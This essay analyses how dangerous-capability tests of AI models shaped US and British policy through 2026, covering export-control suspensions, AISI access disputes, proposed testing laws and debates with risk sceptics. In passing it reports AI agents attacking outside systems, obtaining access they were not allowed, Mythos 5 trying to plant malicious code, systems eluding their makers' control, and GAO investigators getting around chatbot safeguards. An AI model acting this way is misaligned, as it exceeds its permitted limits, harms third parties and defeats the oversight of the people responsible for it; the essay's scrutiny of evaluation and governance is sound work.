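Ten days later the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a smaller group. On 12 June Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export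 controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government was concerned that users might get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Officials had reportedly found ways to do this (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic called the problem narrow, said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, and described the order as a misunderstanding.

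This is the clearest case of a finding that led a government to stop a model, but it differs from an if-then commitment in three ways. The finding was about safeguards, although bypassing them would have mattered little if the model had been bad at hacking. Nobody had announced the consequence beforehand, so Anthropic could not prepare for it. Outsiders could not check the finding.

The order did not keep Mythos 5 from foreigners for long. AISI was testing the model by late July, so any block on the institute had ended within seven weeks. But on 8 July, Liam Byrne, the chair of Britain's Business and Trade Committee, told ministers that the United States had "delayed our access to particular advanced models in recent weeks" (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

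In August the White House finalised the voluntary framework, which covers tests of models' hacking abilities. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that AI agents had broken into companies' systems weeks earlier. The break-ins may have sped up the work, but the June order had already called for it. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

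Five months after the first Mythos results, the US government had a secret framework for tests that developers could decline. It had also shown that it could cut off a model within hours.

### Who may test American models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

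The request had the same rationale as the June order, which offered the US government access to new models before other trusted partners. It implied that testing was valuable enough to compete over, and it showed that AISI's agreements with developers gave the institute little protection. Anthropic had already declined to share Mythos 5.1, saying that only certain US organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs about this in a letter and added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

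The administration reversed its request after 17 days. The Telegraph reported the change, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted it as a softer stance on international safety work. Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that access would continue but, according to The Indian Express, told an interviewer that a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

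Meanwhile the White House was asking companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to carry out the accord. Clayton may let the industry create its own regulator for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

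On 9 October the Force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. This was probably not yet a legal duty, since Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter proposes examining whether the law should require such reporting. The group has 120 days to send the president its findings, which will also cover standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

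CAISSI has become less visible over the same period. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its test results. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the arrangement hope it will bring more money and influence. Critics such as Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice object that decisions of great public consequence need a public explanation. If the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government ignored an alarming result or overreacted to a minor one.

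### Attempts to fix a consequence

By November 2026, politicians in both countries wanted to replace voluntary testing with rules that could stop a release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before deployment. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

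According to MeriTalk, the developer would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. Test results could therefore affect deployment, although the bill leaves the agency to judge how dangerous a result is. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. That clause protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let a dangerous model be released if the NSA had too few testers to finish in time. The bill is still with two House committees.

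In Britain, a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill after hearing that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Society for Computers & Law describes the committee's plan in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator could pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment.

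This division would let AISI keep its present role without treating its tests as a way to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would also move the choice of threshold from companies to people whom voters can remove. Ministers would still need a threshold that AISI could test models against, and the committee lists the lack of defined thresholds among the weaknesses it wants the government to address.

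Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to run compulsory tests, including on models that companies use only internally. One of his five proposed rules would let the authorities block training or deployment if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

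This is an if-then commitment in the form of a law, and it comes nine months after Anthropic dropped the version that bound only itself. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic dropped its commitment because of competition, as it said, since a law would hold its American rivals back too. Amodei argues that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try this with a 14-day wait, which suggests that it still won't accept the full delay alone.

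The next day, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed its hardest simulated attack, "Zero Energy", which had taken AISI five months to build. AISI said the test "was solved the first time we used it", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. As in AISI's earlier simulations, nobody defended the network. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said on 30 November that the world had reached a "tipping point", and he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

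### Leicht's warning

In the essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, Leicht warned that evaluations could lose their political value before governments made them binding. He supports using them in policy, but thought many results had a "rabbit-duck problem", like the drawing that people see as either animal. When testers report that a model did something dangerous under certain conditions, worried readers notice what it did, while sceptics notice that the testers arranged the conditions.

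Leicht thinks both readings are often too simple. A dangerous ability may be a side effect of general progress, and the risk then depends on whether the model would use it or the public could access it. But people outside laboratories also give models bad instructions. As long as both readings seem reasonable, legislators will struggle to agree on a threshold.

Leicht also worried that people were learning to ignore the test results, because companies published alarming findings, released the models anyway, and no visible disaster followed. He argued that if the results showed serious present danger, evaluators should have been demanding an immediate halt. If they showed only where the technology was heading, as he believed, then the alarm about current models was overblown and would make later warnings easier to dismiss.

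To fix this, he proposed that each evaluation lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from no release to unrestricted release. It should also be clear whether the result concerns the present model or future ones, so that people could check later whether anyone had raised a false alarm. Someone other than the evaluators could make the recommendation.

Two events in 2026 support the rabbit-duck argument. Anthropic and the US government drew opposite conclusions from the same reported weakness in Fable 5. That spring, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Its investigators got around the safeguards of all four in under 12 hours and put together attack plans they considered largely viable, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. When GAO released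 its report in November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, said the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that Congress must legislate.

OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans had come from, since the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance, and GAO agreed. The result is still good evidence that capable people can get past the safeguards, but it reveals little about how much the chatbots added.

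Events give less support to Leicht's argument about inaction. If officials had become used to alarming results, they should have reacted less as the results accumulated. But the US government went from rescinding a reporting rule in 2025 to cutting off two models in June 2026, and legislators then cited test evidence when they called for binding rules. They might have acted sooner if companies had not released so many models alongside worrying scores, but there is no way to check.

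Leicht was right about the missing recommendations. AISI told companies how to improve their safeguards, but it planned from the start to publish only selected parts of its results. An outsider who reads that a model completed a 32-step attack can't tell whether AISI thought releasing the model was a mistake. But his suggestion that wider use of tests without binding rules "might make things worse" seems too pessimistic. Without AISI, British ministers would have had to rely on what the developers told them about Mythos Preview.

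Leicht also expected opponents to attack the evaluators' independence, because many evaluators share funders with the groups that campaign for compulsory testing. He cites Dan Hendrycks, who was involved in the evaluation company Gray Swan while helping to draft California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor later vetoed. Government testers avoid that conflict of interest, but CAISI's new closeness to the White House shows that they can have others.

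### What else could have moved governments

The order in which things happened helps to separate the influence of tests from that of incidents, security interests and lobbying.

| US action in 2026 | What it followed | Likely role of test results |
|---|---|---|
| June: order on voluntary testing | Mythos Preview's hacking results in April | Probably large, judging by the timing |
| June: suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported way around safeguards | Large, but the finding is unpublished |
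| September: request to withhold models from AISI | New models with stronger hacking abilities | Indirect; the stated reason was US security |
| September: accord with six companies | Reports of agents escaping control | Small |
| October: demand for incident reports | The same reports | Small |

Incidents can't explain the June decisions, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed its own breaches only at the end of that month. They explain decisions from August onwards much better. The Associated Press links the accord to reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. It also says Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about AI. Neither the reports nor the resignation was a test score, but several of the worst incidents happened during dangerous-capability tests, and those tests influenced governments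 because they went wrong.

Security interests explain the form of American policy well. The administration prioritized hacking, wanted to see new models before its allies did, and kept its testing framework secret. If it had been responding to test results in general, it would probably have shown as much interest in biology, where leading companies had been unable to rule out serious danger since 2025. But hacking tests provided much stronger evidence than biology tests, so a government that cared only about evidence might also have put hacking first.

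Test results also serve governments' security interests. A government worried about foreign hackers has to find out which models would help them. In April 2026, tests provided that information before any publicly known attack did.

Lobbying is harder to trace. The companies got a voluntary accord and may get to run their own regulator, as one would expect if they had influence. But they did not all want less oversight. OpenAI urged policymakers to give the US testing centre more money and support, and Amodei asked for rules that could block his own models. Trump had his own argument for light rules, which was that strict ones would let China catch up. He could hold that view without disputing any test result, so a more alarming score would not necessarily have changed his mind.

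## Whether sceptics of catastrophic risk changed their minds

Trump's view about China did not depend on what the tests found. Many other opponents of strict rules argued that nobody had shown them good evidence of catastrophic danger, and tests might supply that evidence. They pressed this argument hard in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian bill.

### What the bill's opponents asked for

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required companies training large models to test them for dangerous capabilities and adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. On 7 August 2024, four professors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, urged legislators to support it. According to TIME, they called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology".

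On the same day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already a problem (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She cited a paper by the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and others. She also objected that developers did not yet have a standardised evaluation for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a "critical harm", yet the bill tied their legal liability to guidance that nobody had written.

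Better tests could answer the complaint that existing tests were immature, but they could not provide evidence of mass casualties, because testing is meant to allow action before any occur. After Wiener amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still found no "sound evidentiary basis" for its core. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, which would reduce the danger without the need to test models.

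Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom asked for less than Lofgren did. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he openly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted to know where the technology was heading, and capability tests can help show that. In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

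### Probabilities that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan, also a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor raised a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, even though evidence of that might also come too late. A reliable estimate, they argue, needs a record of similar events or a well-tested theory. Astronomers have both for asteroid strikes, but without either, forecasters of AI catastrophe rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that putting a number on that judgement makes speculation look like measurement.

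Forecasters normally earn trust through calibration, which means that about 10% of the events to which they give a 10% chance should happen. This is hard to check for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance and none of them happens. This would occur 37% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 90% of the time if it were 0.1%, so the result barely helps to tell the two apart. There is no record at all for human extinction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* on this point: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions."

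This is a good objection to treating a number like Carlsmith's 5% as a measurement. But if nobody can calibrate such an estimate, the same is true of an estimate of 0.01%, so the objection doesn't support people who think the risk is negligible. It also barely weakens capability tests, because an evaluator can repeat a test, count the successes and work out a margin of error without estimating the chance of extinction. The objection applies again when somebody tries to turn the test result into a probability of catastrophe.

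### Whether waiting for evidence delays it

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make it harder to get. Developers hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report. Companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. Even a record without accidents can mislead people, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which had launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

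They also compare calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They give three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, which from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and which from Lofgren and her colleagues. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the cases differ because large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1965. The tobacco industry was disputing harm that had already happened, while Lofgren was disputing a forecast.

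Casper and colleagues' better argument depends on the difference between limiting what developers may do with AI and regulating how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models, report incidents or publish risk assessments. Limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to introduce reporting duties now, because these would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

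The two sides were closer than their language suggests. Lofgren and Eshoo supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and welcomed its public reporting requirements, and Casper and colleagues want both kinds of measures. The dispute was about liability and other restrictions, which Lofgren feared would stop developers from releasing open models.

Casper and colleagues call the risk of imposing some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is reasonable for registering a model, but they also list independent risk assessments, which could be expensive if they had to include a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

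Later events partly support them. Governments and charities paid for tests before anyone had demonstrated a catastrophic danger, and legislators now cite results that would not exist if everyone had waited for proof. But evaluators and companies produced most of those results without being legally required to, which makes it hard to argue that the veto held the evidence back.

### Twenty-two forecasters look for a decisive question

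In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify evidence that would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported the results in March 2024.

Eleven participants were sceptics and eleven were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, mostly a year or two ahead. The other two sceptics and all the worried participants were domain experts. The researchers found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

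Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic started at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, but little of that drop was due to the sceptics. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were taking the risk more seriously after GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

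The participants also proposed questions that would be resolved by 2030. The one that did most to reduce disagreement was whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar project would conclude that the best models could devise effective strategies for replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, this question would increase agreement more than any other. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

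However, a positive finding would push the two sides further apart in the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues treat as typical.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

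The gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing, because Yael then becomes less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's expectations into a 22.17% chance of a positive finding and report an expected gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22 points or about 5%. Weighting the last two gaps in the table by that chance gives about 21.7, a reduction of one point. They measured the strength of each question on a logarithmic scale and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to a gap in ordinary percentage points. The difference is small, and their abstract gives the reduction as "approximately 1 percentage point".

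Even that point of agreement depends on whose expectations one uses. Yael's 22.9% is already the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by Yael's 31.5% chance of a positive finding, so by Yael's expectations the gap does not shrink. It shrinks only if the calculation includes Blake's lower chance of a positive finding.

Some sceptics would react much more strongly than Blake. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding. Even two separate events in which AI killed increasing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate to only 1.3%.

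The worried participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some would become more worried because powerful AI would seem closer, but others would be a little reassured because evaluators would have caught the problem in time to act.

These are 22 people's guesses about how they would react to imagined news, and they may react differently to real news. The researchers also selected both groups for their strong disagreement. Still, the project gives reason to doubt that a single alarming evaluation would settle the argument.

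No evaluator appears to have given a clear positive answer yet. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained access they were not supposed to have, which resembles part of the behaviour in question, but nobody has shown that the agents could keep themselves running against a determined effort to stop them. One sceptic, called James by the researchers, had pointed out that a model might pass "only barely", and that a positive finding would lead people to work harder on safeguards. Such a finding might therefore not change the sceptics' minds.

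### How sceptics responded to later results

Newsom changed course more clearly than most. After the veto, he worked with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others on what he called a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li was not an obvious ally for Wiener. She had co-written an appeal for evidence-based AI policy that Casper and colleagues criticise, partly because it did not disclose the business interests of five of its 17 contributors, including Li.

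In June 2025 the working group that Li helped to lead reported growing evidence that AI models contribute to chemical and biological weapons risks. The California State Senate quoted the report in support of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which was aimed at catastrophic risk, and Newsom signed it that September. But SB 53 lets developers write their own rules, so it is much less demanding than SB 1047. Newsom had already wanted some action in 2024, so he may have signed SB 53 more because it was a milder bill than because the new evidence had changed his view of the danger.

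Narayanan and Kapoor kept their main position. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they accepted that AI could eventually transform the economy as electricity had, but expected this to take decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They still regarded catastrophic misalignment as speculative. They were responding more to the kind of example Hadshar had collected, in which a system follows its instructions too literally, than to any particular test. They argued that such a system would fail at minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones.

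The attack on Hugging Face is some evidence against that argument, because OpenAI had let its agents keep working despite earlier misbehaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack happened during testing and that society coped. They want policy to make society better at coping, and they put this resilience ahead of keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. They also want governments to monitor how AI is used and how it fails, so their view is close to that of Casper and colleagues, at least on gathering evidence.

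Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has conceded much less. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. When Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He called the studies dubious and said they were meant to get open models regulated out of existence.

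LeCun was objecting to the source. That is reasonable when a company reports on its own product, although Meta had its own stake in open models. The objection is much weaker against hacking results from a public body like AISI. His other main argument, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, does not depend on whether they can break into a network.

Trust mattered in the forecasting project as well. The sceptics would learn most from finding out whether superforecasters as a group had become more worried. The worried participants would learn most from finding out whether leading alignment researchers had changed their minds, but this would not change the median sceptic's view at all. A test result may therefore persuade people mainly through someone they already trust.

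People also doubt different things about AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable and will not lead to general intelligence, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that year that he did not think AI threatened human extinction, though he considered its risks serious. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, accepted that the model could find flaws in important systems and argued that a technology this powerful "should not be governed solely by the internal judgment of its creators". They based their case for public control on its hacking ability, without needing to claim that AI would take over the world.

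### Why accepting a capability need not mean expecting a catastrophe

The sceptics in the forecasting project gave low estimates because they thought that many things would have to go wrong within a few decades, that killing everyone would be very difficult, that there was little evidence AI systems would try to do so, and that people would probably respond to early signs of danger. Capability tests address only some of these reasons.

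An example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI systems to gain a dangerous capability, use it against humanity, and defeat every attempt to stop them. A sceptic gives each step a 10% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. A worried person gives them 80%, 60% and 50%. An evaluator then proves beyond doubt that the capability exists.

| | Sceptic | Worried person | Gap in percentage points |
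|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% | 80% × 60% × 50% = 24% | 23.9 |
| After the test | 10% × 10% = 1% | 60% × 50% = 30% | 29 |

Both people accept the result completely, and both become more worried. The sceptic's estimate rises tenfold, and the worried person's rises by a quarter. Whether the test brought them closer depends on the measure. The gap between their estimates grows by about five percentage points, but the ratio of the worried person's estimate to the sceptic's falls from 240 to 30.

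The sceptic in this example is taking the evidence into account. A result about hacking or biology removes a doubt about what a model can do but leaves the other two steps open. To move the sceptic much further, researchers would need evidence that models would use the capability against people on a large scale, or that people could not stop them. In the incidents of 2026, agents attacked outsiders without permission, which should make a sceptic somewhat less confident in rejecting the second step. But in AISI's case people stopped the most serious attack, which a sceptic can count in favour of human defences.

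A sceptic can move from disputing one step of the argument to disputing another and still be fairly consistent. Someone who said from the start that the weak step was the one about motives has not lost the argument, but someone who said in 2023 that models would never be able to hack, and says in 2026 that hacking was never the issue, has lost one and should admit it. It is often hard to tell from public statements which of these has happened, because people seldom say in advance which result would change their minds. The forecasting project made its participants write this down, so asking the same 22 people again would be more informative than collecting more quotations from famous sceptics.

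People may agree on policy more easily than on probability. Several sceptics in the project considered a 1% risk high. One thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying exactly as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Someone with that view could support strict precautions after one convincing test and still think that those who had always called for them were badly wrong about the odds.

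## Whether capability tests narrow the picture of harm

Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe think it is already doing harm. When Zoe Lofgren opposed SB 1047, for example, she named discrimination and misinformation as existing problems. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), *Nature* told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

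Critics make similar complaints about dangerous-capability tests. They say that harm depends on how people use a model, so a test of the model alone misses it, and that slow or widespread harms never cross a threshold. They also say that the tests take attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, and that public institutions have narrowed their work to match. The first two complaints concern what a test can measure, but the last two concern priorities, and better tests would not answer them. A government with a perfect test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons would still have to decide how much to spend on countering that threat and how much on countering discrimination.

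### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and include a link for an employee to open. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

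Disinformation raises the same problem. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarise true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Similarly, most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

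These examples show the limits of refusals, but they are a much weaker objection to capability tests, because it is useful to know that a model can carry out a whole attack even if nobody knows who will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They think people can misuse any model, so testers should find out what a model newly allows attackers to do and warn defenders. Their example is a model that gathers information from social media, writes a phishing email, takes over an account, steals data and hides its traces. Two years later, AISI's 32-step simulated attack was close to what they had asked for.

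They want outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason not to look too hard. If a company finds that its model produces dangerous text, it can avoid bad press by training the model to stop. If it builds the best hacking program it can and the program works, it may have no fix, and would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model attackers could use. This conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't always keep companies quiet. OpenAI made roughly that admission about GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

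Judgements about context can also go out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a framework for assessing marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that from existing tools. They and their colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent. By 2026, open models were only months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, so the assessment of vulnerability searches would need to be redone. Narayanan and Kapoor also counted keeping cells alive among the hard parts of making a biological weapon, but more than half of Active Site's novices managed it with only the internet for help.

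### Where the model itself makes the difference

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. It is therefore weaker for a case like Mythos 5's attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where no user was hiding a purpose from the model. The setting still mattered, because AISI had given its agents internet access and had given some of them faulty instructions. But in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack far more often than other models in the same setting, so the difference came from the models.

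*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), an earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, fits this result well. Cullen makes the modest claim that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

Shevlane and colleagues had given another reason to test the model by itself. Many rules, such as the draft EU AI Act, classed certain uses of AI as high-risk, but a model with dangerous capabilities may be risky even in a use that looks harmless. If the model behind a homework helper can guide a novice through making a weapon, a terrorist can sign up for the homework helper. A developer also has to decide how well to guard a model against theft before it has any users, when there is no context to study.

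### Tests of people and institutions

Before she co-wrote the call for an evaluation science that drew on car safety, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed adding other kinds of test in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). The paper divides evaluation into three layers. The right-hand columns apply them to two of the dangers that critics and evaluators discuss.

| Layer | Biological weapons | Misinformation |
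|---|---|---|
| Capability: what the model produces | Can it answer questions about practical virology? | Can it write a convincing false article? |
| Human interaction: what happens when people use it | Do novices with the model complete more laboratory work? | Do readers believe the article? |
| Systemic impact: what happens to society | Do more people attempt attacks, and do suppliers stop them? | Do people lose trust in the news? |

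According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, capability tests give early signs of harm but are not sufficient evidence of it. The work on biological weapons supports this. Models beat most virologists at answering questions, but they made little measurable difference to how novices performed in a laboratory. The results in the top row of the table were more alarming than the later results in the middle row.

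The same example shows that evaluators of dangerous capabilities study people as well as models, though less often because it costs more. The bottom row is harder to fill because some effects emerge only when very many people use a system, so no test before release can measure them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reached a similar view in *Under the radar?* (2024) after interviewing 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It wrote that model safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum". It valued laboratory tests but wanted evaluators to pair them with tests of particular applications, designed around what individual regulators need to know. A medical regulator, for instance, would learn more from watching patients use a health chatbot than from the underlying model's exam results.

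It also found that current tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest, and that people affected by AI systems had little part in designing the tests. This criticism also applies to dangerous-capability tests, though less obviously. Biosecurity experts can judge better than most citizens which skills an attacker lacks, but how much risk is acceptable is a separate question, and companies have mostly decided it themselves.

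The institute thought governments' use of evaluations was most viable for exploring which risks deserve attention, less viable for investigating a particular model or company, and least viable as part of a licence that a developer needs before release. It still wanted regulators to have the power to block unsafe models. So the objection about context is partly an argument for stronger government control, based on evidence beyond a model's score.

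### Harms that never cross a threshold

Some harms depend so much on how society uses a model that testing the model could hardly detect them. Suppose five employers each use a different hiring program, and each program wrongly rejects a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If the programs' mistakes are independent, all five will reject the same qualified applicant about once in 3,000 cases (0.2<sup>5</sup>). If all five employers use the same program and it makes the same mistake each time, the applicant has a 20% chance of being rejected everywhere. Testing any one of these programs would show a 20% error rate in both situations, because the test doesn't measure how many employers use the program.

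Shevlane and colleagues call dangers of this kind structural risks. They deliberately excluded these risks, explaining that they depend heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model, on which model evaluation "sheds less light". Their reason is sound, but their definition of extreme harm includes a serious decline in public debate and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. Structural change could cause either of these, as could misuse or a misaligned model. The proposal therefore leaves out one of the main routes to outcomes it counts as extreme.

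Karnofsky makes a similar concession about if-then commitments. He designed them for dangers that someone can prevent, such as a single catastrophic attack. Risks that build up over many smaller incidents, he writes, may be too hard to anticipate and may be best handled by "noticing and reacting". He adds that the most important AI risks may not be the ones that now get the most analysis.

A government could still write a conditional rule for some cumulative harms, such as a promise to investigate if complaints of discrimination in automated hiring doubled. But that rule would depend on monitoring after release, and the first evidence would come from people who had already missed out on jobs. This may be acceptable if the government can stop the harm and partly compensate the people affected. It becomes much riskier if employers have dismissed their recruitment staff by then and can't easily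 go back.

Some people who take existential risk seriously raise a version of this objection. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which a single overwhelming event causes catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can't recover. A related worry is that people will lose their influence little by little. A company lets AI systems handle its accounts, then its hiring, then its strategy, because at each step they do the work better or more cheaply. Governments do the same. Eventually nobody understands the work well enough to take it back, or anyone who tried would lose to competitors that still relied on AI.

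Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems that seek power, but here people give it to them. Every model involved could pass every test for self-proliferation and never resist being switched off. METR's time horizon would show roughly which work companies *could* delegate, but not how much they had delegated or whether anyone could still overrule the system. Thresholds for automating AI research are more relevant, because automating that work could speed up all the other changes, but they also measure what a model can do rather than who is in charge.

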